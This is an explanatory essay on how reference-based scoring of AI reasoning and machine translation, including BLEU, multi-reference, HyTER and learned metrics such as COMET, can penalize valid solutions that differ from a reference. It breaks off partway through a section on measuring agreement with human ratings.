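# Do reference-based scores of AI reasoning penalize valid but unfamiliar solution paths?

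## What it means to score reasoning against a reference

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually solve a hard problem by writing out a series of steps and then a final answer. Researchers score these solutions to compare models, and developers do so to decide what a model in training should learn. Expert readers are slow and expensive, so many scoring methods instead compare the model's text with a reference, meaning a translation, worked solution or answer that someone prepared in advance. But most problems have more than one correct solution, so a model can reason correctly and still lose marks because it took a different route from the reference.

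*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), which scores step-by-step solutions to science problems with images, warns that comparing against a single worked solution may unfairly penalize valid reasoning that is structured differently. Machine translation researchers faced the same problem more than twenty years earlier, because a sentence has many good translations and a scoring program usually has only one of them as a reference.

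### Ten people shaking hands

Ten people meet, and each shakes hands once with every other person. How many handshakes are there? In the reference solution, each person has nine partners, so 10 × 9 counts every handshake twice, and the answer is 10 × 9 / 2 = 45.

Another solver lines the people up. The first shakes nine hands, the second has eight left to shake, the third has seven, and so on, which gives 9 + 8 + ... + 1 = 45. This is a valid alternative, a correct solution whose method or steps differ from the reference. A third solver follows the reference's layout but forgets that nobody shakes their own hand, and writes 10 × 10 / 2 = 50.

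Suppose a marker compares each step of a solution with the reference by hand. A step earns one point if the reference has the same step with the same numbers, half a point if the numbers differ, and nothing if the reference has no such step.

| Reference | Invalid near-copy | Points | Valid alternative | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 10 people has 9 partners | Each of 10 people has 10 partners | 0.5 | The first person has 9 partners | 0.5 |
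| Multiply: 10 × 9 = 90 | Multiply: 10 × 10 = 100 | 0.5 | The others add 8, 7, ..., 1 | 0 |
| Halve: 90 / 2 = 45 | Halve: 100 / 2 = 50 | 0.5 | Add up: 9 + 8 + ... + 1 = 45 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.5 | | 0.5 |

The wrong solution scores a full point higher than the right one. An extra half point for reaching 45 would not close the gap. A stricter marker who gave no credit for steps with different numbers would stop the near-copy from scoring higher, but the valid alternative would still get zero.

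Counting shared symbols produces the same order. Of the seven symbols in "10 × 10 / 2 = 50", five have a match in the reference equation (the reference contains only one 10, so the second 10 has no match). The sum from 9 down to 1, written in full, has 19 symbols and shares four of them: 9, 2, = and 45. The 2 matches by accident, because the reference uses it to halve and the sum uses it as a number of handshakes.

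Valid alternatives are common in real problems too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grouped the solutions that members of the online community Art of Problem Solving had posted for 80 problems from American mathematics competitions. They counted two solutions as different only if the decisive move differed, and still found 217 strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem. One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. A solver can get the answer, 1,260, by counting the orderings of all nine cubes, which match the towers one to one because the ninth cube is always the one left over, or by splitting the towers into three cases by the color of the leftover cube and adding 280 + 420 + 560.

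Multi-reference scoring, which compares an output with several references and usually keeps the best match, reduces the penalty for valid but unfamiliar solutions but evidently does not remove it in competition mathematics. In the handshake problem, adding the sum from 9 to 1 as a second reference would give the valid alternative full marks. But when Yang and colleagues asked four AI models for several solutions to each problem, the models together produced 50 valid strategies that were not among the 217.

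### Scores with and without a reference

A reference-based score compares an output with one or more references, while a reference-free score needs only the problem and the output. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) includes both kinds of score for reasoning steps. One of its reference-free scores checks for pairs of steps that contradict each other, which requires no worked solution.

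Their reference-based score for "reasoning alignment" automates the hand-matching above. A program turns every step into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the most similar reference step for each step of the solution. For a solution with steps h₁ to h_N and a reference with steps r₁ to r_K, the score is the average over all i of

[1 + max over j of cos(hᵢ, rⱼ)] / 2

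where cos, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, equals 1 when they point the same way. Two companion scores take the worst match instead of the average. "Missing step" finds the reference step with the weakest counterpart in the solution, and "redundancy" finds the solution step with the weakest counterpart in the reference. Consider the handshake sum under these definitions. It never halves anything, so it will tend to score badly for a missing step, although it lacks nothing. Its second step will tend to look redundant, although the solution would collapse without it.

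*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) separates a step's validity, meaning that it contains no errors, from its utility, meaning that it helps to reach the answer. A common way to measure utility is to check whether the step follows the known solution. By that measure, the line "the others add 8, 7, ..., 1" has no utility, and anyone who reads the score as a measure of validity will conclude that the solver made a mistake.

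### Answers, steps and marking errors

Developers face the same choice of what to compare when they train a model. Outcome supervision gives the model feedback only on its final answer, while process supervision gives it feedback on each reasoning step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two at OpenAI on competition mathematics. A program could check the final answers, but the researchers relied on people to label each step positive, negative or neutral. They then used those labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Step labels are expensive because, according to *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a human expert must evaluate every step or a formal verifier must check every inference. Using a worked solution as the reference is a cheaper substitute for expert review.

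Checking only the final answer against a reference answer of 45 sorts the three handshake solutions correctly. It also accepts a solver who gets 50 and then subtracts 5 for no reason. That is a false positive, an invalid solution or step that a score marks right or rates highly. A false negative is the opposite error, a valid solution or step that a score marks wrong or rates low. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines a rate for each:

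- The false positive rate, ρ⁺, is the probability that an incorrect response earns the reward.
- The false negative rate, ρ⁻, is the probability that a correct response fails to earn it.

Both rates depend on what the designer means by "correct". Rewarding the solver who subtracted 5 is appropriate if the aim is a right answer, but an error if the aim is valid reasoning. Such errors can be frequent on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a 2024 benchmark in which the share of right-answer solutions with invalid reasoning reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. Comparing steps with a worked solution can catch these cases, but it raises the risk of false negatives, since a valid step from another method may also fail to match.

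Not all unfamiliar solutions deserve credit. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines science problems that a model can answer by a shortcut, and distinguishes methods that derive the answer from those that merely recover or confirm it. Differing from the reference does not by itself make a method a shortcut. Adding 9 + 8 + ... + 1 is a legitimate solution because it derives the answer, whereas recalling 45 from an earlier exercise only recovers it.

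### How a reference enters a score

The comparison can take several forms, and the handshake sum fares differently under each.

- Word overlap. A program counts the words or symbols that the output shares with the reference, as BLEU, the best-known translation metric, does. The sum shares very few.
- Similarity of meaning. A program compares vectors, as in the alignment score above. Rewording should matter less here, but adding and halving are still different operations.
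- A marking scheme, which lists the points to award or deduct for specific parts of a solution. A scheme with a point for "divides by 2 to correct the double count" has nothing to offer a solver who never counted double.
- A solution that evaluators show to an AI judge, a language model that they ask to score another model's output. The judge may recognize the sum as valid, or may treat the reference as the required method.
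- Labels or rewards in training. *VerifyBench* (2025) writes a reference-free reward as a function of the question and the response, and a reference-based reward as a function of the question, the response and the reference answer. Some developers instead reward a model for assigning a high probability to the reference answer. Errors at this stage affect what the model learns as well as how it ranks.

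There is direct evidence that measures of word overlap and similarity of meaning track method poorly. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 80 pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems and had people judge whether each pair used the same approach. Both a word-overlap distance and a vector distance sometimes put two solutions by the same method further apart than two solutions by different methods. One cause is that nearly all correct solutions share some material, such as the restated conditions of the problem, and the median word overlap among correct solutions to a problem was 61.2%. The other cause is rewording. Small local changes, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to push same-method pairs further apart than different-method pairs.

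Lee and colleagues measured how varied a model's solutions are, not how well they match a reference. But their distances are of the same type as those used in reference-based scoring, and the way they behave suggests that such scoring penalizes unfamiliar solutions somewhat haphazardly. A solution that follows the reference method in unusual notation may lose marks, while one that uses a different method may not, because it shares so much routine text with the reference.

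### A lower score and a lower rank

A low mark for a valid alternative underrates that solution. Such marks can also distort a comparison between two systems, depending on how often each departs from the reference.

Take two systems that each produce a valid solution 80% of the time. A valid solution scores 1.0 if it follows the reference and 0.6 if it does not, and an invalid one scores 0.2. System A follows the reference in 90% of its valid solutions, perhaps because its developers trained it on textbooks in the same style. System B does so in 50%. Their averages are:

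- A: 0.8 × (0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.6) + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.808
- B: 0.8 × (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6) + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A appears far better than B, although the two systems are equally good. B cannot catch up by improving its reasoning. If every one of its solutions were valid, it would average 0.80 and still trail A, which fails on one problem in five. If both systems departed from the reference equally often, the departures would not affect their ranking. At a rate of 50%, both would average 0.68, and whichever then became more reliable would move ahead.

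Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) acknowledged in *BLEU* that a fluent phrase such as "East Asian economy" is penalized heavily if every reference reads "economy of East Asia". They argued that this effect cancels out when systems are compared, as long as the metric treats all systems similarly and the references come from several translators with different styles.

Researchers test such assumptions by meta-evaluation, which measures how well a metric's scores agree with human ratings. One standard measure, described in *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), is the share of system pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as human raters. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar test of an automatic grader for olympiad-style proofs. The grader's average grades for 14 models had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with those of human experts, but the paper still recommends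 that humans verify individual grades.

A metric that agrees well with human ratings overall can still score some systems more generously than others, so equal treatment has to be measured rather than assumed. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) examined XCOMET, the translation metric that had agreed best with human ratings in a 2023 competition. For Chinese-to-English translation, an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for one system and −10.2 for another, where higher is better. Human raters ranked one system last of 15, but XCOMET ranked it 12th. The study does not trace these differences to unusual wording, so it cannot show that references caused them.

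Scoring against a reference can also penalize answers harshly while leaving their order mostly intact. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that when AI judges were given deliberately false solutions to structured physics questions, some correct student answers received almost no marks because they didn't match those solutions. Yet for one judge, Google's Gemini, the correlation with the human ranking fell only from 0.845 to 0.744.

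### Where the comparison with translation holds

Translation is a useful precedent because it poses a very similar problem. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) points out that a sentence has a huge number of good translations, and that many of them differ much more from one another than from a bad one. Changing one word can ruin a translation, just as changing a 9 to a 10 ruins the handshake solution.

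The comparison fails because a reader can establish that an output is good without seeing the reference. For example, they can confirm that 9 + 8 + ... + 1 equals 45 and that the sum counts each handshake once. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) lists arithmetic, constraint checks and proof checking as ways to test validity directly, with judgement against a rubric as a weaker fallback. Direct checking works even when nobody has a solution to compare with. In December 2026 Anthropic released a paper, credited to its model Claude, that gives a negative answer to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, along with a version of the proof written in Lean. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), three separate proof-checking programs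 accepted the Lean version.

People have to grade translations by judgement, because no program can settle their quality in this way, and these judgements vary. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), the errors that different annotators marked in the same translations overlapped by 59%, which the paper describes as reasonably good agreement. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) also measures how far annotators disagree with their own earlier scores. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) found that two human judges agreed on whether a mathematical proof in ordinary prose was correct in 90.4% of the cases they both graded. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because it is easier to agree on a yes-or-no verdict than on the location of an error.

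Some questions about a reasoning step are harder to settle than whether its arithmetic is correct. Lightman and colleagues used their neutral label for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. How much a solver may leave unsaid is also partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which the annotators of one dataset marked as a necessary step and those of another did not.

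## BLEU and the problem of the single reference translation

BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", scores a machine translation by the words and phrases it shares with one or more human translations. Papineni and colleagues introduced it in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human ratings, and it was the field's main metric for most of the next two decades. How it treats valid alternative translations is unusually well documented, because researchers have varied the number, quality and style of the references and measured the effects.

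### The formula

BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one word to four, it calculates the share of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference. These shares are the precisions p₁ to p₄. Repeating a correct word would inflate them, so BLEU clips the number of matches for each n-gram to the most times it occurs in any single reference. If the reference contains "this" once, the output "this this this this" has a p₁ of 1/4 rather than 4/4.

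The score combines the precisions by their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Precision alone would favor short outputs made of safe phrases, so a brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score of any output shorter than the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. If there are several references, r is the length of the one closest in length to the output. Scores run from 0 to 1, though researchers usually multiply them by 100.

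*A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the reference "This did not bother anybody." and the valid alternative "Nobody was bothered by this." By contrast, "This did not bother everybody." changes only one word of the reference but wrongly implies that some people were bothered. All three sentences have six words if the full stop counts as a word.

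| Share of n-grams found in the reference | "This did not bother everybody." | "Nobody was bothered by this." |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 5/6 | 2/6 |
| Pairs | 3/5 | 0/5 |
| Runs of three | 2/4 | 0/4 |
| Runs of four | 1/3 | 0/3 |
| BLEU | 53.7 | 0 |

The near-copy's precisions multiply to 1/12, whose fourth root is 0.537, so it scores 53.7. The good translation shares no two-word sequence with the reference, which makes the product, and therefore its score, zero. The fragment "This did not bother" scores higher than both, at 60.7, because all of its n-grams match and only the brevity penalty lowers its score.

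In practice BLEU is less harsh than this. The program adds up matches over a whole test set before dividing, so one sentence without matching phrases cannot make the overall score zero. Researchers who want scores for single sentences replace the zeros with small fractions, which is called smoothing. With the kind of smoothing Bawden and colleagues used, "Nobody was bothered by this." gets about 10, less than a fifth of the near-copy's score.

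### Shuffled sentences with the same score

BLEU is strict about vocabulary but lax about order. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, worked out how lax. A shared phrase earns the same credit wherever it appears in the output. Anyone can therefore cut a translation at every pair of neighboring words that has no match in the references, shuffle the pieces, and keep all the credit. A translation of k words with b matching pairs falls into k − b pieces, so it has at least

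(k − b)!

orderings with a similar score. Their example, about a man boarding a plane to Miami, has 18 words (counting punctuation) and 10 matching pairs. That makes 8 pieces and 8! = 40,320 orderings, one of which begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm". Words without a match can be anything at all. The output contains "when" and "taken", which none of its four references has, and "black" and "helicopters" would have done just as well.

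Some sentences from one of the best-scoring systems of 2005 could be reordered in more than 10⁷³ ways without losing points. No real system shuffles its output like this, and the number falls as translations come closer to the reference, so the calculation is weak evidence of how often BLEU goes wrong. It does show that outputs of very different quality can share a score, so a higher score need not mean a better translation. Yet a valid translation loses points if it uses "interfering" where the reference has "meddling".

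### Where BLEU and human judges disagreed

In 2005 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluated seven entries in Arabic-to-English translation. Human judges ranked one entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. In one sentence, that entry had "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and "interfering" where the reference had "meddling". The judges gave the sentence 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's content it conveyed. A rival translation with roughly as many matching n-grams got 3 and 2 because it failed to convey that an official was boycotting a conference.

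Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in human ratings that BLEU scores account for, with and without this entry. Leaving it out raised R² from 0.14 to 0.87 for adequacy and from 0.002 to 0.742 for fluency. The six other entries were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts, and most of their developers had tuned them to raise BLEU. For the unusual entry, English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. BLEU therefore ranked similar systems reasonably well but badly underrated the one that produced its translations differently.

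Seven entries with one outlier are weak evidence, so the researchers ran a second test on French-to-English translation. They compared Systran, a rule-based system, with two statistical systems. They deliberately weakened one of the statistical systems by training it on 1/64 of the data, which brought its BLEU score down to slightly above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and BLEU again greatly underestimated Systran's quality.

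Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded from these two cases that BLEU is suitable for tracking small changes to one system or comparing systems with similar strategies, but not for comparing systems that work in radically different ways.

The NIST judges also rated adequacy against a reference translation, without looking at the Arabic, but they recognized "will not attend" as a way of saying "would boycott". The unusual entry dropped in the ranking because BLEU matched words. A reader who understood both the translation and the reference could use the same sort of reference without making that mistake.

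### The style of the translator

A system can also score higher by translating the way the reference translators do. Translators tend to stay close to the original's word order and vocabulary, which produces text that differs from what people write in their own language. Linguists call this translationese. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) suspected in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* that such references favor machine translations with the same habits and penalize more natural ones.

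To test this, they had linguists reword the German reference translations from a 2019 competition. In a trial with 100 sentences, the linguists made only minor changes, which had little effect on scores. The researchers then told them to change as much as possible without changing the meaning. The linguists were to read the sentence several times, note its key concepts, write a new version without looking at the old one, and then rework any phrases that were still too similar. One source sentence was the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The standard German translation keeps this order, while one of the paraphrases starts with the problems in Harlem's churches and says they make the bells fall silent.

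BLEU scores were much lower against the paraphrased reference than against the standard one, but they ranked the systems more as human raters did. The system that raters liked best scored 43.6 against the standard reference and 15.1 against the paraphrased one. Among the seven systems that raters liked best, it ranked sixth with the standard reference and first with the paraphrased one. Across all 22 systems, Kendall's τ, which measures how far two rankings agree and equals 1 when they are identical, rose from 0.72 to 0.79, so BLEU put about eight more of the 231 pairs of systems in the same order as the raters did. On data from 2018, τ rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

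So a reference can lower every system's score and still rank the systems better. The matching phrases help explain why. The four-word run that the winning system most often shared with the standard references was ", sagte er ." (", he said."), which a translation matches mainly by keeping the English sentence structure. The runs it most often shared with the paraphrases were more informative, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake", which a good translation has to contain whatever its style.

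Freitag and colleagues also tested three systems for which they expected standard references to produce misleading scores. One was trained only on texts paired with their translations. Another used a second model to rewrite its output to sound more natural (automatic post-editing). The third was also trained on German text that a machine had translated back into English (back-translation).

| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
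|---|---|---|---|
| Paired texts only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| Automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| Back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

The worst system scored highest against the standard reference. Scoring against the paraphrased reference put the systems in the right order, though each was only 0.2 points ahead of the next. Freitag and colleagues point out that if standard references misled researchers this way for years, some may have abandoned methods that improved translations.

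More accurate references did not produce the same benefit. Human raters gave the paraphrases 81.8 out of 100 for adequacy and the original references 85.3. The researchers also built a reference set from the best-rated of four versions of each sentence. That set scored 95.3, but its τ was 0.79, no higher than that of the paraphrases. They suspect that raters are a little unfair to paraphrases, because a translation that follows the source is easier to check.

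But restructured references do not always help. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, compared four Czech translations of the same English news, ranging from ordinary commercial work to versions by translation scholars. They measured how well six metrics agreed with human ratings of individual sentences. Average agreement (τ) was 0.129 with the worst translation as the reference, 0.154 with one from a high-quality commercial vendor and 0.147 with the scholars' version. The scholars had often rearranged sentences to suit Czech word order, so the machine translations, which stayed closer to the English, matched their version less well.

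One study ranks whole systems and the other single sentences, so their results don't directly conflict. Together they suggest that the best style of reference depends on the translations being scored. A literal reference will underrate good systems that translate freely, but if all the good systems translate literally, a free reference may just make matches rarer and the scores noisier. Zouhar and Bojar expected the scholars' version to become more useful as language models produced more fluent translations.

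### Adding references

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to use several references, but test sets have rarely had more than one because translators are expensive. In the example above, a second reference reading "Nobody was bothered by this." would raise the valid alternative's score from 0 to 100.

Bawden and colleagues tried to get this benefit cheaply by generating the extra references automatically. They trained a model on about 20 million English sentences with paraphrases and used it to reword the references for translations into English from seven languages. They then measured the correlation between systems' BLEU scores and their human ratings. Averaged over the languages, it was:

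| References | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Original only | 0.905 |
| Plus one paraphrase | 0.922 |
| Plus five paraphrases | 0.925 to 0.929 |
| Best metric for each language in the 2019 competition | 0.985 |

The ranges come from using different methods to vary the paraphrases. Most of the gain came from the first paraphrase, and adding 10 or 20 brought no further improvement. The best set of five paraphrases raised the correlation for Russian from 0.862 to 0.929, but paraphrases made almost no difference for Finnish and Gujarati.

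Human paraphrases helped somewhat more than automatic ones. For 500 sentences translated from German, two English speakers wrote five paraphrases each of the references, making them as different from one another as they could. The correlation rose from 0.895 to 0.948, compared with 0.939 for the best automatic method. The human paraphrases were about twice as varied in vocabulary as that method's, but the extra variety improved the correlation only a little.

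One reason is that additional references also match bad translations. Bawden and colleagues compared pairs of translations of the same sentence to see whether BLEU gave the higher score to the one human raters preferred. Adding the human paraphrases as references corrected BLEU's ranking in 8.3% of comparisons and made a correct ranking wrong in 6.5%. BLEU makes this worse by pooling the references, so an output can get credit for matching one phrase from each. Adding "Nobody was bothered by this." as a second reference raises the score of the muddled output "Nobody did not bother anybody." from 76 to 80. Callison-Burch and colleagues had warned that such accidental matches become more likely with every added reference.

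Another reason is that additional references may share the faults of the original. When Freitag and colleagues gave BLEU two standard translations, τ was 0.75, lower than the 0.76 it reached with the better one alone. With two standard translations and two paraphrases, τ was also 0.75, although one paraphrase set alone gave 0.79. The paraphrases had little effect there because most phrases that matched them also matched the standard translations.

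Scoring an output against each reference separately, and taking the average or the best score, avoids the pooling. Zouhar and Bojar did this and found that all their metrics improved. With all four Czech translations the average τ was 0.166, compared with 0.154 for the best single translation. In a larger pool that included edited versions, the gains continued up to about seven references. But when *SQuALITY* (2022) tried the method on summaries of long documents, additional references did not improve agreement with human ratings. Although the reference summaries were diverse, an output got much the same score whichever one the metric used.

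### Billions of references

If a few references cover too little, the obvious remedy is to write down every valid translation. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, came surprisingly close for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences. Their annotators did not write whole translations. They typed alternatives for short phrases and then combined them into longer ones. For the Spanish words for "the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi", an annotator might enter:

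- five versions of "prime minister", such as "premier" and "head of government"
- two patterns for adding the country, "the Italian ..." and "the ... of Italy"
- two versions of the name, with and without "Silvio"
- three ways to arrange the name and the title

These few entries produce 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 60 phrases. A whole sentence contains many such choices, and the number of options at each one multiplies the total. When the researchers merged all the annotators' work, the median sentence had more than 10¹¹ translations. A program stores them as a network in which each path is one translation, and can search it without listing the paths.

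The HyTER score is the smallest number of edits needed to turn the output into any path in the network, divided by the length of that path. A perfect translation should need no edits. When the researchers ranked five Chinese-to-English systems, HyTER's ranking agreed with the human judges' ranking, but the rankings from BLEU and two other common metrics did not.

But the networks were incomplete. Independent professional translations differed from the nearest path by an average of 19% for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were trivial, such as an optional "the", "this" for "that", or the spelling of a name, but the rest were harder to predict.

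Billions of references were not always better than four. Dreyer and Marcu compared the metrics with the number of corrections a person had to make to each output. For single Chinese sentences, the correlation was 0.46 for BLEU with one reference, 0.61 for BLEU with four and 0.71 for HyTER. For Arabic, it was 0.51, 0.68 and 0.64. The comparison should favor HyTER, which also counts edits, so its slightly lower correlation in Arabic suggests that a handful of independent translations can provide much of the benefit of billions. They also take far less work to produce than HyTER's reference networks, which took between 4 and 7.5 hours per sentence, or at least 8,000 hours for a test set of 2,000 sentences.

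### Human translations against one another

Scoring one professional translation with another as the reference shows how much BLEU deducts for legitimate variation. Shen, Ott and colleagues did this for three language pairs in *Mixture Models for Diverse Machine Translation* (2019). They also scored each human translation against all the others together, and machine translations against the same number of references.

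| Language pair | Human translations | One human against one other | One human against all the others | Machine against as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 10 | 35.5 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| English to French | 10 | 46.5 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| Chinese to English | 3 | 25.3 | 38.0 | 33.9 |

With a single reference, a human translator scores between 25 and 47 out of 100. Dreyer and Marcu's data give similar figures, about 40 for Arabic and 28 for Chinese. These translations contain some mistakes, but hardly enough to explain losing more than half the points. With nine references, the German score roughly doubles but is still 30 points short of 100.

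The machine translations scored as high as or higher than the human ones in German and French. This does not establish that they were better, because output made of the most common phrases will match one reference or another more often than a translator's original phrasing will.

Today the human reference may well be worse than the machine translation it is used to score. At the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), expert annotators mark errors in the human references as well as in the machine output. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that a human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs it examined from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one error. A system that departs from such a reference may be correcting an error, and word matching will lower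 its score for doing so.

### From wording to method

Some of these problems are specific to comparing strings of words. A translation can lose credit for using a synonym or for a mismatch over "the" or "that", yet keep credit when its phrases are shuffled. Learned translation metrics were an attempt to avoid these problems.

Paraphrasing references may help less when scoring reasoning than it did for translation. All good translations of a sentence express the same content, so a paraphrase of one reference can stand in for many of the others, and even a very free paraphrase keeps the names and numbers that a good translation must contain. But two solutions to a math problem may have little in common beyond the question and the answer. For example, one solver might count the pairs among 10 people by halving 10 × 9, and another by adding 9 + 8 + ... + 1. Rewording the first solution as thoroughly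 as Freitag's linguists reworded translations would still leave a solution that halves 90, which wouldn't improve the second solver's score. An additional reference for reasoning has to come from solving the problem in another way.

HyTER's shortcut has the same limitation. HyTER can store billions of translations because a choice in one phrase rarely restricts the choice in the next. But the steps of a solution depend on one another, so a solver who has multiplied 10 by 9 cannot continue by adding 8. A network of solutions would need a separate branch for each method, and someone would have to think of each method before adding it.

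The findings about ranking are not specific to wording, and there is good reason to expect them in reasoning as well. If all the worked solutions come from one tradition, adding more from that tradition will do little to correct a bias toward models that learned from it.

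## Learned translation metrics and how they are checked against human ratings

Because BLEU is strict about wording, translation researchers built metrics that compare the meanings of words, and later trained metrics to predict human ratings. These metrics can give a high score to a valid translation that shares few words with the reference. Researchers check whether they do by comparing their scores with human ratings, but which metric looks best depends on whose ratings they use and how they measure agreement.

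### BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET

BERTScore still matches words, but it gives partial credit. A language model called BERT turns each word of the output and the reference into a vector that depends on the words around it. A program then calculates the cosine between every output word and every reference word. If the output has m words, the reference has n, and sᵢⱼ is the cosine between output word i and reference word j, then

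Precision P = (1/m) × the sum over i of [max over j of sᵢⱼ]

Recall R = (1/n) × the sum over j of [max over i of sᵢⱼ]

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Apart from a rescaling, precision is the reasoning alignment score of Golovneva and colleagues, computed over words instead of steps. Suppose the reference reads "constant meddling" and the output reads "constant foreign interfering", and the best matches have cosines of 0.95 for "constant", 0.80 for "interfering" and 0.40 for "foreign". Precision is the average over the three output words, 0.72. Recall is the average over the two reference words, 0.88, and F1 is 0.79. BLEU would give no credit for "interfering".

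*BERTScore* (2019) recommends F1 for translation. The metric is not trained on human ratings. It uses word vectors from BERT, which learns them by predicting hidden words in ordinary text. Words that appear in similar surroundings, such as "anybody" and "everybody", tend to get similar vectors, so BERTScore may barely penalize a translation that confuses the two words.

*BLEURT* (2020) added training on human ratings, in three stages that *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) describes. The developers start with BERT. They then alter Wikipedia sentences automatically by having BERT fill in blanked-out words, translating the sentences into another language and back, or dropping words. For each pair of original and altered sentences, the model learns to predict several automatic scores, including BLEU and BERTScore, and whether one sentence follows from the other. This stage used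 1.8 million examples, according to *MISMATCH* (2023). The model learns from human ratings of real outputs only in the last stage, so it relies on those ratings to correct any flaws it picked up from learning to predict scores such as BLEU.

BLEURT compares the output only with the reference. In *COMET* (2020), Rei, Stewart and colleagues introduced a metric of the same name that also uses the source text. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) explains its structure. A multilingual language model turns the words of the source, output and reference into vectors, a pooling step condenses each text into a single vector, and a small network converts the results into a score. Developers can train the network to predict a rating or to rank competing translations. Rei and colleagues trained three versions, each on a different kind of human judgment: overall ratings, how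 much a person had to edit the output to correct it, and detailed error annotations.

Because COMET also takes the source text as input, it could learn that "will not attend" is faithful to the Arabic even though the reference has "would boycott". How well it learns this depends on the ratings in its training data. If few of the highly rated translations differ much from their references, training does little to stop the network from using similarity to the reference as a sign of quality.

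### Scoring without a reference

Translation researchers call scoring without a reference "quality estimation." The widely used CometKiwi works much like COMET but takes only the source and the translation. Many newer systems are AI judges that score a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it only with the source. None of these systems can penalize a translation for departing from a reference, but they may have other biases.

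In one example of such a preference, the metrics used in *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) rated fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. The researchers were trying to produce references without human translators. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents in up to five ways each, scored every version with three reference-free metrics, and kept the one with the best combined rank for each document. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, though nine of these were false alarms over Indonesian, which it had confused with Malay. For 54 of the 198 documents to be translated into Kazakh, the chosen translation was in another language, and in 51 of those cases it was Russian. When the researchers subtracted points for output in the wrong language, no such translations were chosen.

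A Kazakh reference should make this mistake less likely, but references do not reliably prevent it. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested how well metrics could identify catastrophic translations, those that a human annotator had rated below 10 out of 100. They used an F1 score, which combines the share of catastrophic translations a metric found with the share of translations it flagged that were in fact catastrophic. For Serbian, where some systems had used the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic, a second human annotator scored 86% and the AI judge Claude 4, without a reference, scored 73%. COMET, with a reference, scored 42%, and chrF, which counts the character sequences an output shares with the reference, scored 17%.

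### Measuring agreement with human ratings

Meta-evaluation can test a metric on whole systems or on single outputs. At the system level, researchers average each system's metric scores over a test set and compare these averages with average human ratings. At the segment level, they compare scores and ratings for individual segments, which used to be single sentences but are often paragraphs in recent WMT competitions.

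Pearson's correlation, r, measures how close the points come to a straight line when one plots metric scores against human ratings. With hᵢ for the human rating of item i, mᵢ for its metric score, and a bar for an average,

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

Kendall's τ uses only the order. For every pair of items, one checks whether the metric and the human ratings prefer the same one. If they agree on C pairs and disagree on D, and there are no ties,

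τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Pairwise accuracy, C / (C + D), gives the same information on a different scale. An accuracy of 50% corresponds to a τ of 0, and 90% corresponds to a τ of 0.8.

Because Pearson's r depends on distances, one extreme item can dominate it. Consider five imaginary systems:

| System | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
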